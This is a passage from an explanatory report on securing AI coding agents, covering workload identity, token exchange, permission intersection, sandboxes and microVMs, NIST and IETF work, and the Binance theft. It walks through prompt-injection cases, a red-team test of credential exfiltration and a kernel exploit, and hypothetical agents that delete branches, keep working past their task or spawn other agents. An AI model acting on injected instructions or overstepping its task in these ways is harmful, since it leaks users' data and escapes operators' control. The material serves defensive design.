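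4. If the facts match, the helper hands over a short-lived certificate, its private key, and the public keys for checking other workloads' certificates.
5. Before the certificate expires, the helper supplies a new one over the same connection.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* calls the helper the "SPIRE Agent", although it has nothing to do with AI.

Two workloads can now use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. An attacker who copies only the certificate therefore can't impersonate the workload.

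The socket in step 3 can conflict with the admission rule for agent sandboxes described earlier. According to Evertrust, which sells certificate software, the socket is usually in a directory on the node, and the rule forbids mounting the node's directories in a container. An operator who wants both the socket and the rule has to supply the socket another way.

### Which software is calling, and on whose behalf

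The coding agent's certificate identifies the software. If ten developers use agents started from the same manifest, all ten agents can match the same registration entry and get the same name. The service still has to identify the developer each agent is working for.

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration from June that carries both pieces of information. A user called Alice asks an agent called `summarizer-tech` to summarise a document. Her request makes four hops:

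| Hop | Software identified by certificate | Information about the user and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's browser to the user service | None for the browser | Login token for Alice |
| User service to the agent service | User service | Alice has delegated to `summarizer-tech` |
| Agent service to the document service | Agent service | Signed token with both names |
| Document service to the policy engine | Document service | A query with both names |

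The signed token comes from a token exchange, in which a program swaps one token for another. The internet standard RFC 8693 defines the procedure. Alice first logs in through Keycloak, an identity server, and gets a token containing only her name. When she chooses the agent, a proxy in front of the agent service intercepts her request and sends her token to Keycloak, which returns a new token containing her name, her departments and the agent's name. The agent service forwards this token to the document service, which checks Keycloak's signature, reads the two names and requests a decision from the policy engine.

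The agent service's own code takes no part in the exchange, so an operator can put another service behind the same proxy without adding login code to it.

The token in Red Hat's demonstration puts the agent in the subject field, `sub`, and Alice in the actor field, `act`. RFC 8693 makes the user the subject and the agent the actor. Red Hat's order works as long as every service uses it, but a service written to the standard would treat `summarizer-tech` as the user and Alice as the actor working on its behalf. It would then look up the wrong permissions and write misleading logs.

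Red Hat could have given each user a certificate instead, but SPIRE is designed for long-running services that an operator registers at deployment, while users log in and out all day.

According to Red Hat, a compromised service can't forge the token, and a thief can't use a stolen token to get past the certificate check. Both claims are reasonable, but they treat theft of the certificate and theft of a token as separate cases. An attacker who takes over the agent service gets its certificate and every token that passes through it, and can then act for any user whose token is still valid, within the limits the policy engine applies.

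### Rights that the user and the agent share

The demonstration's policy engine, Open Policy Agent, applies a rule that Red Hat calls permission intersection. Let U be the set of things the user may access and A the set the agent may access. When the agent works for that user, its effective rights are:

E = U ∩ A

Alice belongs to engineering and finance. Red Hat's policy gives each agent its own list, which leads to these results:

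| Agent | Agent's rights | Rights when working for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| `summarizer-tech` | Finance, engineering | Finance, engineering |
| `reviewer-ops` | Engineering, admin | Engineering |
| `summarizer-hr` | HR | None |

Under this rule, `reviewer-ops` can't open finance documents, even though Alice can, so an injected instruction can't make it collect them. Alice also can't use the agent to get admin documents, which she has no right to open herself. If the service checked only the agent's rights, she could ask `reviewer-ops` to fetch one, making the agent a confused deputy.

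Landlock also intersects its layers, but they stay in force for the life of the process. The policy engine computes the intersection for each request, so one running agent can serve Alice and then a colleague with different rights.

An agent's name alone does not give it access. Red Hat notes that an agent deployed as `summarizer-everything` would have no access until the policy granted it. Anyone who can edit that policy can widen an agent's rights, so the policy file needs as much protection as the credentials.

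The intersection can still contain much of the excess permission described earlier, because the rule is only as precise as the two sets. Alice may want a summary of one engineering document, but the intersection lets the agent read every engineering document. In the running example, if the developer and the agent may both push to several repositories, the intersection includes all of those repositories, not just the one with the bug.

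The running example also has what Red Hat calls the "last mile" problem. GitHub, Slack and Amazon's file storage don't accept Keycloak's token, because each has its own way of authenticating callers. Something has to translate the token into a credential that GitHub accepts, with no more rights than the intersection allows. Red Hat left this for a later part of its series. A proxy that inserts credentials, as OpenShell's does, is a natural place for the translation.

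### How long a stolen credential works

Red Hat's certificates last one hour. Suppose an attacker copies one together with its private key, and nobody can revoke it early. If the theft happens t minutes after SPIRE issued the certificate, the copy works for another 60 − t minutes. The longest possible time is 60 minutes. If theft is equally likely at any moment of the hour, the average is:

(1/60) ∫₀⁶⁰ (60 − t) dt = 30 minutes

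The same calculation works for other lifetimes. The last column assumes an attacker who downloads data at 100 megabits per second for the average time:

| Lifetime | Longest use of a stolen copy | Average use | Data copied in the average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1.9 GB |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 22.5 GB |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 540 GB |
| No expiry | Until somebody cancels it | Depends on detection | No fixed limit |

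The 30-minute average holds if the agent uses each certificate until it expires, but programs usually renew earlier to avoid a gap between certificates. If the agent replaced its certificate every 30 minutes, any certificate an attacker stole would have at least 30 minutes left, and the average would rise to 45.

Certificate expiry limits only copies that an attacker has taken out of the container. An attacker who still controls a process in the container can request each new certificate from the local socket for as long as the container runs.

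A policy change at the resource can act sooner. If the document service asks the policy engine about every request, an operator can remove an agent's rights by editing one rule, and the next request fails. Red Hat points out that this doesn't require redeploying the agent. The attacker can then use the stolen copy for d minutes, the time it takes the company to notice the theft and change the policy, or until the copy expires, whichever is shorter:

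min(60 − t, d)

If the theft happens at minute 10 and the operator notices and changes the policy 15 minutes later, the attacker gets 15 minutes of access instead of the 50 they would get if nobody noticed.

The change also stops the legitimate agent, because the policy engine can't distinguish the original credential from the copy. In the running example, the bug fix would fail at step 40 unless the operator restarted the agent under a different identity.

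How soon a change in rights takes effect depends on where the service gets its information. Red Hat's token includes Alice's departments. If the policy engine relied on that list, removing Alice from finance in Keycloak wouldn't affect a token she already had. The agent's rights are in the policy itself, so a change to those takes effect at once.

Tokens are easier to misuse than certificates because many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST recommends tokens that are short-lived, narrow in scope and valid for only one service. It also recommends DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession), an extension that makes the caller prove it holds a private key, so a token copied from a log file is useless without that key.

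### What an identity can't establish

Attestation checks how a workload was started and where it runs. In the running example, SPIRE confirms that the request comes from the `coder` container in the right part of the cluster. By step 24, the agent may have read an injected instruction and run code from a malicious package. SPIRE would still renew the certificate, because the container's name and location haven't changed.

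*SPIFFE*, from HashiCorp, which sells software for managing secrets, says an agent's SPIFFE ID "proves its origin, capabilities, and trust level". The claim about origin is fair, but the other two go too far, because in Red Hat's demonstration an agent's capabilities come from the policy engine, and nothing in the process of issuing a certificate measures how trustworthy the agent is.

Several programs may also share one identity. According to Evertrust, SPIRE can recognise a workload by facts such as its pod, container and Unix user. The harness, the shell and the test program in the running example can have all three in common. If the registration entry has no finer condition, code in a malicious package could connect to the socket during the tests and receive the agent's certificate. To prevent this, the operator could run the tests in a separate container with no access to the socket,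 or keep the certificate in a proxy outside the agent's container. The proxy would have the same limits as the credential proxies described earlier.

Red Hat's demonstration has a similar limit. The agent service is a gateway for several agents, and the document service receives the gateway's certificate, so only the token distinguishes `summarizer-tech` from `reviewer-ops`. Red Hat says its deployment software, Kagenti, can give individual agents their own SPIFFE identities where the deployment supports it.

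A correctly identified agent can still be misled. Suppose Alice asks `reviewer-ops` to review an engineering document, and an attacker has planted an instruction in it to copy an unreleased design into the review. The policy engine allows the request because the certificate is genuine, the token correctly identifies Alice and the agent, and both are allowed to read the design. The intersection of their permissions keeps finance and admin documents out of the attacker's reach, and the logs show afterwards which agent acted for which user, but neither prevents this leak.

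Agents on a developer's laptop often don't have a separate identity. NIST warns in its August post that an agent running under the local user's account can impersonate that user and has all the user's access. If the agent in the example used the developer's saved GitHub login, GitHub would record the push in step 40 as the developer's own. NIST suggests running local agents in a hardened harness or a tightly controlled container, which limits what they can reach but doesn't by itself let GitHub identify them.

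### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to work out how existing identity standards should apply to agents. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper for a possible project. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments by 2 April on identification, authentication, authorization, logging and prompt injection. Several of their questions match problems in the running example:

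- Should an agent's identity last for one task or stay fixed?
- How can an organisation limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions?
- How can an agent prove that it has authority for a specific action?
- What can limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds?

The paper proposed building on standards that companies already use. The candidates included SPIFFE and SPIRE for identifying agents, and OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access your account, for granting them limited rights. Others were for creating and deleting agents' accounts or expressing detailed access rules. One of the three suggested uses was software development and deployment. The project would cover agents inside an organisation and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work.

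The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. The Digital Chamber, a trade association, advised NIST to extend mature standards instead of replacing them, and to keep an agent's identity separate from its permissions.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that OAuth and two related login standards are fundamentally inadequate for large groups of short-lived agents that work together, because their controls are too coarse and take too little account of context. It proposes decentralized identifiers, which don't depend on a central registry, and digitally signed statements about each agent. Red Hat's demonstration is some evidence against the broadest version of this argument, since it uses standard components to delegate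 a user's rights to an agent. But it involves one company, one identity server and one agent at a time. The argument is stronger for agents from several organisations that share no identity server, a case that NIST's first effort mostly leaves out.

In an August post that drew on the comments, NIST sided with the existing standards. It warned against sharing credentials, long-lived keys, broad access, running agents under users' own accounts and relying too heavily on human approval. It also identified a risk in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. One feature of the protocol lets an agent ask its user for more information, and an agent could use it to ask for a password. The protocol includes a warning against using the feature for sensitive information.

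On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Jadhav (2026) reported in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover how organisations issue, verify and revoke tokens. On 27 October, NIST published a second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

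Galluzzo's conference entry for a talk on 10 November described the practical demonstration as "planned". NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI" (for "Super Intelligence") where the concept paper used "AI". The centre has published a summary of the responses and now accepts comments continuously. It has not yet published the practice guide that the concept paper set as its goal, which is to include worked examples built in NIST's laboratories.

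### Internet standards for workloads and agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes standards such as RFC 8693, is working on the protocols themselves. NIST's August post mentions several that address gaps in the running example:

| Specification | What it could add to the running example |
|---|---|
| WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) | An identity for the agent that works across different systems |
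| Rich Authorization Requests | Permission to push to one repository, instead of a general right to use repositories |
| Transaction Tokens | A record of the original request that follows it from service to service, with rights that narrow at each delegation |
| DPoP | Protection against the use of a copied token |

NIST treats DPoP as something organisations can already use, but describes WIMSE as emerging and Transaction Tokens as still exploratory in how they carry this information. Services also have to support these specifications. For example, a permission limited to one repository helps only if GitHub can issue or enforce it.

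*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. The groups discussed whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If the ten developers' agents described above share one identifier, an operator can't cut off a hijacked copy without stopping the other nine.

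Subagents complicate this further. Suppose the coding agent starts a second agent to search for the missing library in step 23. The registry could check which program is calling, which copy of it, which agent started it and which developer is responsible. Flanagan doubts that every service needs all of this information. A service can confirm that an agent has authority for an action without identifying who granted it, and knowing which software is calling is little help in deciding whether to allow the request.

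A separate session at the meeting, called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), covered how to trace what agents do and who delegated the work. Such records help establish who was responsible after an accident, but they can also expose the user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the airline and other services received the same lasting identifier for that agent, they could combine their records and learn much more than any of them needed. Red Hat's token has a smaller version of this problem because it gives the document service a list of Alice's departments even when the decision depends on only one.

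## Launch rules and identity controls compared on the same events

Suppose the coding agent in the running example has both kinds of protection. Its sandbox has file rules, a limit on the number of processes and a list of allowed hosts, all fixed at launch. The agent also has its own GitHub account, so GitHub can check each request against that account's permissions. The table lists six things that could go wrong.

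| Event | Where it is visible | What can stop it | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the production key | In the kernel | Launch rules | Which directories the file rules allow |
| It sends source code to a permitted host | At the sandbox's proxy and the receiving service | Sometimes either one | Whether the agent can use an outsider's account there |
| It deletes a colleague's GitHub branch with a valid token | At GitHub; at the proxy it looks like an ordinary push | Identity controls | Branch protection |
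| It keeps working after the fix is finished | Everywhere, as normal activity | Either one | A time limit, or a signal that the task is over |
| It starts a second agent | In the kernel if local; at the service that starts it if remote | Launch rules for a local agent, identity controls for a remote one | The process limit; the right to create agents |
| A package exploits a kernel flaw | Often nowhere | A separate kernel | The runtime named in the manifest |

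### Events on the agent's own machine

If the developer left the `.ssh` directory off the list of allowed paths, the kernel refuses to open the production key, whatever account the agent runs under. Identity controls don't apply at this point, because reading a local file sends no request to any service. The production server can act only when someone tries to log in with the key, and it will let them in if it trusts anyone who holds the key. If the company replaced the key with short-lived credentials, there would be no key file to steal.

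A kernel flaw can defeat those same file rules, since the kernel enforces them. In July, Red Hat (2026) ran three copies of a coding agent on one cluster. One copy had a Kata microVM, one had OpenShell's rules, and one had both. Red Hat then tried two attacks on each:

| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent's environment variables to an attacker's server | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
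| Exploit the kernel flaw CVE-2026-31431 | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

The flaw had been in Linux for nine years before anyone found it. With all of OpenShell's protections active, the exploit still altered data that another container on the same machine was using.

Red Hat sells the microVM product and contributes to OpenShell, so it had an interest in showing that customers need both. Red Hat also ran the upload command directly, without the language model. This is a fair test of a network rule because it assumes the injection has already worked. But the upload went to a server that wasn't on the permitted list, so the test doesn't cover sending data to a permitted host.

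Identity controls don't detect a kernel exploit, and they can mislead people after one. SPIRE's helper program stores certificates for the workloads on its node, so an attacker who took over the node could probably collect them and make requests that other services would accept as genuine.

### Events at a remote service

When the agent sends source code to a permitted host, the result depends on whose credentials it uses. If it uses its own GitHub account to push to an attacker's repository, GitHub can refuse because the account has no rights there. In the attack on Claude Cowork, the files went to the attacker's account with valid credentials for that account, so the receiving service had no reason to refuse. A proxy that replaces any credential the agent supplies with the company's own would prevent this kind of upload.

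Identity controls are clearly stronger against the branch deletion. Red Hat's example OpenShell rule allows GET requests to a host and blocks DELETE requests. Such a rule would stop a deletion through GitHub's web API, but `git push --delete` sends the same kinds of request as an ordinary push, to the same paths, so the `push_fix` rule would let it through. GitHub receives the branch's name and the requested change, and can refuse the deletion if the branch is protected. A narrower token is less useful, because GitHub's repository write permission covers both pushing and deleting branches.

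Suppose the push in step 40 succeeds and the agent continues to step 41, where it reorganises code nobody asked it to touch. The launch rules permit step 41 just as they permitted step 4. An operator can set a time limit on the container, but a limit long enough for a slow bug fix leaves the agent hours to spare after a quick one. Short-lived certificates don't help, because SPIRE renews them for as long as the container runs. Both kinds of control need a reliable signal that the work is over. For example, when someone merges the fix, a program outside the sandbox could delete the container and disable the agent's account.

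If an agent starts a second agent from the shell, the second inherits the first one's file rules and counts towards its process limit. The two usually share an identity as well, so GitHub can't distinguish them. If the first agent instead asks a cloud service to start the second, none of the sandbox's rules apply to the new agent. The service then has to decide whether the first agent may create others, and it can do that only if the request is made under that agent's own identity.

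### Local and remote resources

If the agent obtains an administrator's GitHub token, it can change many more repositories, but it still can't read the production key, because launch rules govern resources on the machine whoever asks for them. If a thief copies the agent's own token to a laptop with no sandbox, the launch rules no longer apply. The token still has the same limited rights at GitHub, because identity controls govern resources outside the machine and don't depend on where the caller runs.

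Neither kind of control can determine whether a permitted action serves the task. The colleague's branch may be an abandoned experiment the developer asked the agent to delete, or it may contain two weeks of unmerged work. The command, the account and the permission are the same in both cases. Branch protection would block both deletions, and a developer who finds that inconvenient may switch it off.

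### Managed Agents: credentials away from the code

Anthropic's Managed Agents and NVIDIA's NemoClaw protect credentials differently. Managed Agents, released in April 2026, is a service that runs agents for customers.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company first put the harness, the session log and the code Claude wrote into a single container. The container also held credentials, so to steal them an attacker only had to inject an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

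Anthropic considered narrower tokens, but objected that they rely on an assumption about what Claude can't do with limited access, and Claude keeps improving. It moved the harness out of the container instead. The harness now calls the container as it would any other tool, and the log is in a third place. Credentials follow one of two routes:

- For Git, the service uses the repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox and connects the token to the local Git setup. The agent can then push and pull without handling the token.
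- For other services, the tokens stay in a vault. The agent calls a proxy, which identifies the session, fetches the right token and makes the request.

A compromised sandbox still contains the source code, and access to the repository is valuable even without the token. For example, an injected agent could delete a branch. VentureBeat's conclusion in April that a compromised sandbox contains nothing an attacker can reuse therefore goes too far.

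Anthropic also doesn't explain where the Git token is stored. Developers often put one in a configuration file inside the repository, where any program in the sandbox could read it. Anthropic's claim that tokens are out of reach can be true only if it supplies the token another way, such as through a proxy.

### NemoClaw: the whole agent in a sandbox

According to NVIDIA's spring documentation, NemoClaw runs the whole agent inside the sandbox, including the harness. OpenShell's file and network limits therefore also cover the harness's own actions, and would have applied to uploads like Grok Build's.

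The early version stored the model provider's credentials on the host in a plain text file, which NVIDIA protected only with file permissions. VentureBeat reported that tokens for Telegram, Slack and Discord entered the sandbox as environment variables. It considered the main difference between the two products to be how far each kept credentials from code.

That difference is smaller in NVIDIA's later documentation, which describes how OpenShell's proxy inserts the real credentials into request headers and parts of web addresses. A Telegram bot's token goes in the address, so the change probably covers it.

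The designs still differ in where the harness runs. In Managed Agents, malicious code in the sandbox can't alter the harness or the log, because both are outside it. In NemoClaw, such code runs alongside the harness. Red Hat, however, objects to designs that sandbox only the tools, because they leave the agent process itself exposed. This objection is strongest when the harness runs on the customer's machine with the customer's access. The Managed Agents harness runs on Anthropic's servers and, according to Anthropic, never handles credentials.

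Customers can also combine the two approaches. Red Hat tested Managed Agents with OpenShell as the sandbox, on a laptop and on a cluster. Anthropic's cloud ran the model and the harness, while a worker program on the customer's side fetched each task, carried it out and returned the result. For a coding agent, those results include much of the source code it reads, so some of the customer's data leaves its machines even though the tasks run there.

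### Red Hat's combined design

Ableidinger (2026), in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, presents a design from September with three parts. Containment restricts what an agent can reach, identity establishes which agent is calling, and governance controls its actions. OpenShell and microVMs can provide the containment, and SPIFFE certificates with token exchange can provide the identity. Red Hat's wider set of controls also includes attack tests, signed software images, and checks on the content of prompts and tool calls.

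In a framework from May, Red Hat (2026) asks designers to assume at each layer that the layer above has already failed. Applied to the combined design, that gives the following:

| What fails | What can still limit the damage |
|---|---|
| A content check misses an injected instruction | File and network rules, which apply whatever the model decides |
| A kernel flaw defeats the file rules | The microVM, which protects the host and other containers |
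| The network rules allow too much | The receiving service, which can refuse requests beyond the agent's rights |
| The agent's rights at a service are too broad | The sandbox, which limits the programs and addresses that can use them |
| Every layer permits a harmful action | The logs, which help people find the agent responsible and cut it off |

The July test is evidence for the microVM's role here and for the network rules. It didn't include identity controls, so the third and fourth rows are inferred from the design. Some of that design was still unfinished in September, when OpenShell was a Developer Preview in Red Hat's AI platform and Red Hat had yet to add its planned SPIFFE identities for agents. Stevens (2026), in *AI agent security sees Red Hat layer masked keys and sandboxes*, reported in November that the company was relying on masked credentials, layered sandboxes and an identity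 for each agent.

Extra layers help less if one flaw can defeat several of them. Suppose the file rules and the network rules each fail in 1 in 100 attacks. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in 1 in 10,000 attacks. But if 1 in 1,000 attacks exploits a kernel flaw that disables both, the combined failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000.

Red Hat acknowledges this problem in its test, where OpenShell's proxy shared a kernel with the agent. Even in the copy with both protections, OpenShell ran inside the microVM. Exploiting a different flaw that affected the guest kernel might have disabled the network rules while the host stayed safe. Running the proxy outside the microVM would avoid this.

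### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its internal AI tools. Binance has published a first report, but Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* notes that the investigation continues and that the company is withholding some technical details. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives this sequence:

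- In June, Engineer A, who worked on Binance's wallets, downloaded a malicious copy of a developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned about A's role and colleagues.
- In September, Engineer B attended a fake job interview and downloaded an "assignment" that installed malware on a work computer.
- On 20 October, the attackers used B's computer to access the internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of A and Engineer C. They found a token for deploying containers on A's computer.
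- On 29 October, they logged in to C's computer, used A's stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran a malicious script.

According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the script targeted the service that signs wallet transactions. The attackers took 233.46 million XRP within four minutes, then took other currencies. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

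These accounts leave out what the AI tool normally did and how it gave the attackers access to two more computers, so any judgement about what would have stopped the attackers is inference.

A sandbox would probably have helped most in September. If B had opened the assignment in a microVM with no access to the rest of the computer, the malware would have had little to steal, but B would have had to choose to use one. A sandbox around the AI tool might also have helped, though only if the tool didn't need access to employees' computers for its ordinary work.

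Identity controls could have applied at more points in the attack. If the AI tool had used only the rights it shared with B, the attackers could not have used it to reach A's computer unless B already had that access. The attackers used A's credentials from C's computer, so credentials tied to A's device might have failed there, but they had also compromised A's computer and could perhaps have sent the request from it. If tokens had expired after an hour, the attackers would have needed a new one on the day of the theft.

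An admission check that accepted only approved images might have rejected the container. Agent Sandbox's rule might not have, because it checks a container's privileges and not what its program is for.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers apparently didn't need one, because they could submit withdrawals through a service that could sign them. Credential proxies and vaults have the same limit, since keeping a key secret doesn't stop an attacker who can send requests through the service that uses it.

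A delay or a second approval for very large transfers might have stopped the last step. But Binance describes the attackers' method of authorising transactions as "advanced", so they may have been able to get around either control.

Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* reports that in November the company's co-CEO said Binance had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push and would now tighten them. This makes it more plausible that excess access contributed to the theft, but doesn't prove it.

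### Which control to build first

The best argument for starting with a sandbox is that a separate identity achieves little while the agent can still use someone else's. If a developer gives the agent its own GitHub account but leaves their personal login where the agent can read it, an agent hijacked by prompt injection can push with that login.

A sandbox also requires no changes by GitHub or any other service. Red Hat estimates that its OpenShell guide takes about 15 minutes to complete. Red Hat reports that banks and telecoms companies want to prove to auditors that an agent could not have accessed a resource. A fixed rule can support that proof better than a model's judgement can.

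The case for starting with identity controls is that an agent can do its worst damage on other machines. Red Hat describes a production database deleted in nine seconds, with no recovery. If an agent needs to connect to a database, its sandbox has to permit the connection, and the database must then accept or reject each operation. A rule at the database also covers agents on laptops and cloud services where the company doesn't control the sandbox.

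Many companies haven't taken the first steps towards this. VentureBeat cites a survey of 228 IT and security professionals in which 43% used shared service accounts for agents and 68% couldn't distinguish agents' activity from people's in their logs.

For the coding agent in the running example, the sandbox should come first, because without it the agent could act under the developer's identity. The developer can also protect important branches the same day by changing settings at GitHub. For an agent that works mainly through remote services, such as one that updates customer records from an otherwise empty container, identity controls should probably come first, because the agent's account may give access to every customer's records.

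### Running costs

The published costs aren't enough to decide between launch rules and identity controls, because they measure different things. In April, Managed Agents cost $0.08 per active hour, plus the usual model charges. If ten developers each kept an agent active for six hours a day, 21 days a month, the company would pay about $101 a month on top of the model charges. That price covers the whole hosted service, so the cost of keeping the credentials separate is unknown.

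Anthropic reports that moving the harness out of the container cut the median wait for a session's first output by about 60%, and the 95th percentile by more than 90%. The time was saved by starting the model before the container was ready and by not creating containers for sessions that never use one. VentureBeat takes this as an answer to the objection that security adds delay, but a coding agent needs a container almost at once, so it would still wait for one at its first command.

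NemoClaw's main drawback, according to VentureBeat, is the staff time it takes, because an operator has to approve each new destination. VentureBeat expects this work to grow in proportion to the agents' activity. That seems too pessimistic for routine bug fixes, which use the same registry and GitHub repositories every time and need few new approvals after the first run.

Identity checks add work to each request. Agrawal (2026) gives no measurements but warns that a helper program beside every agent container could cause heavy delays. Agrawal also reports that Red Hat is exploring shared components on each node to exchange tokens instead.
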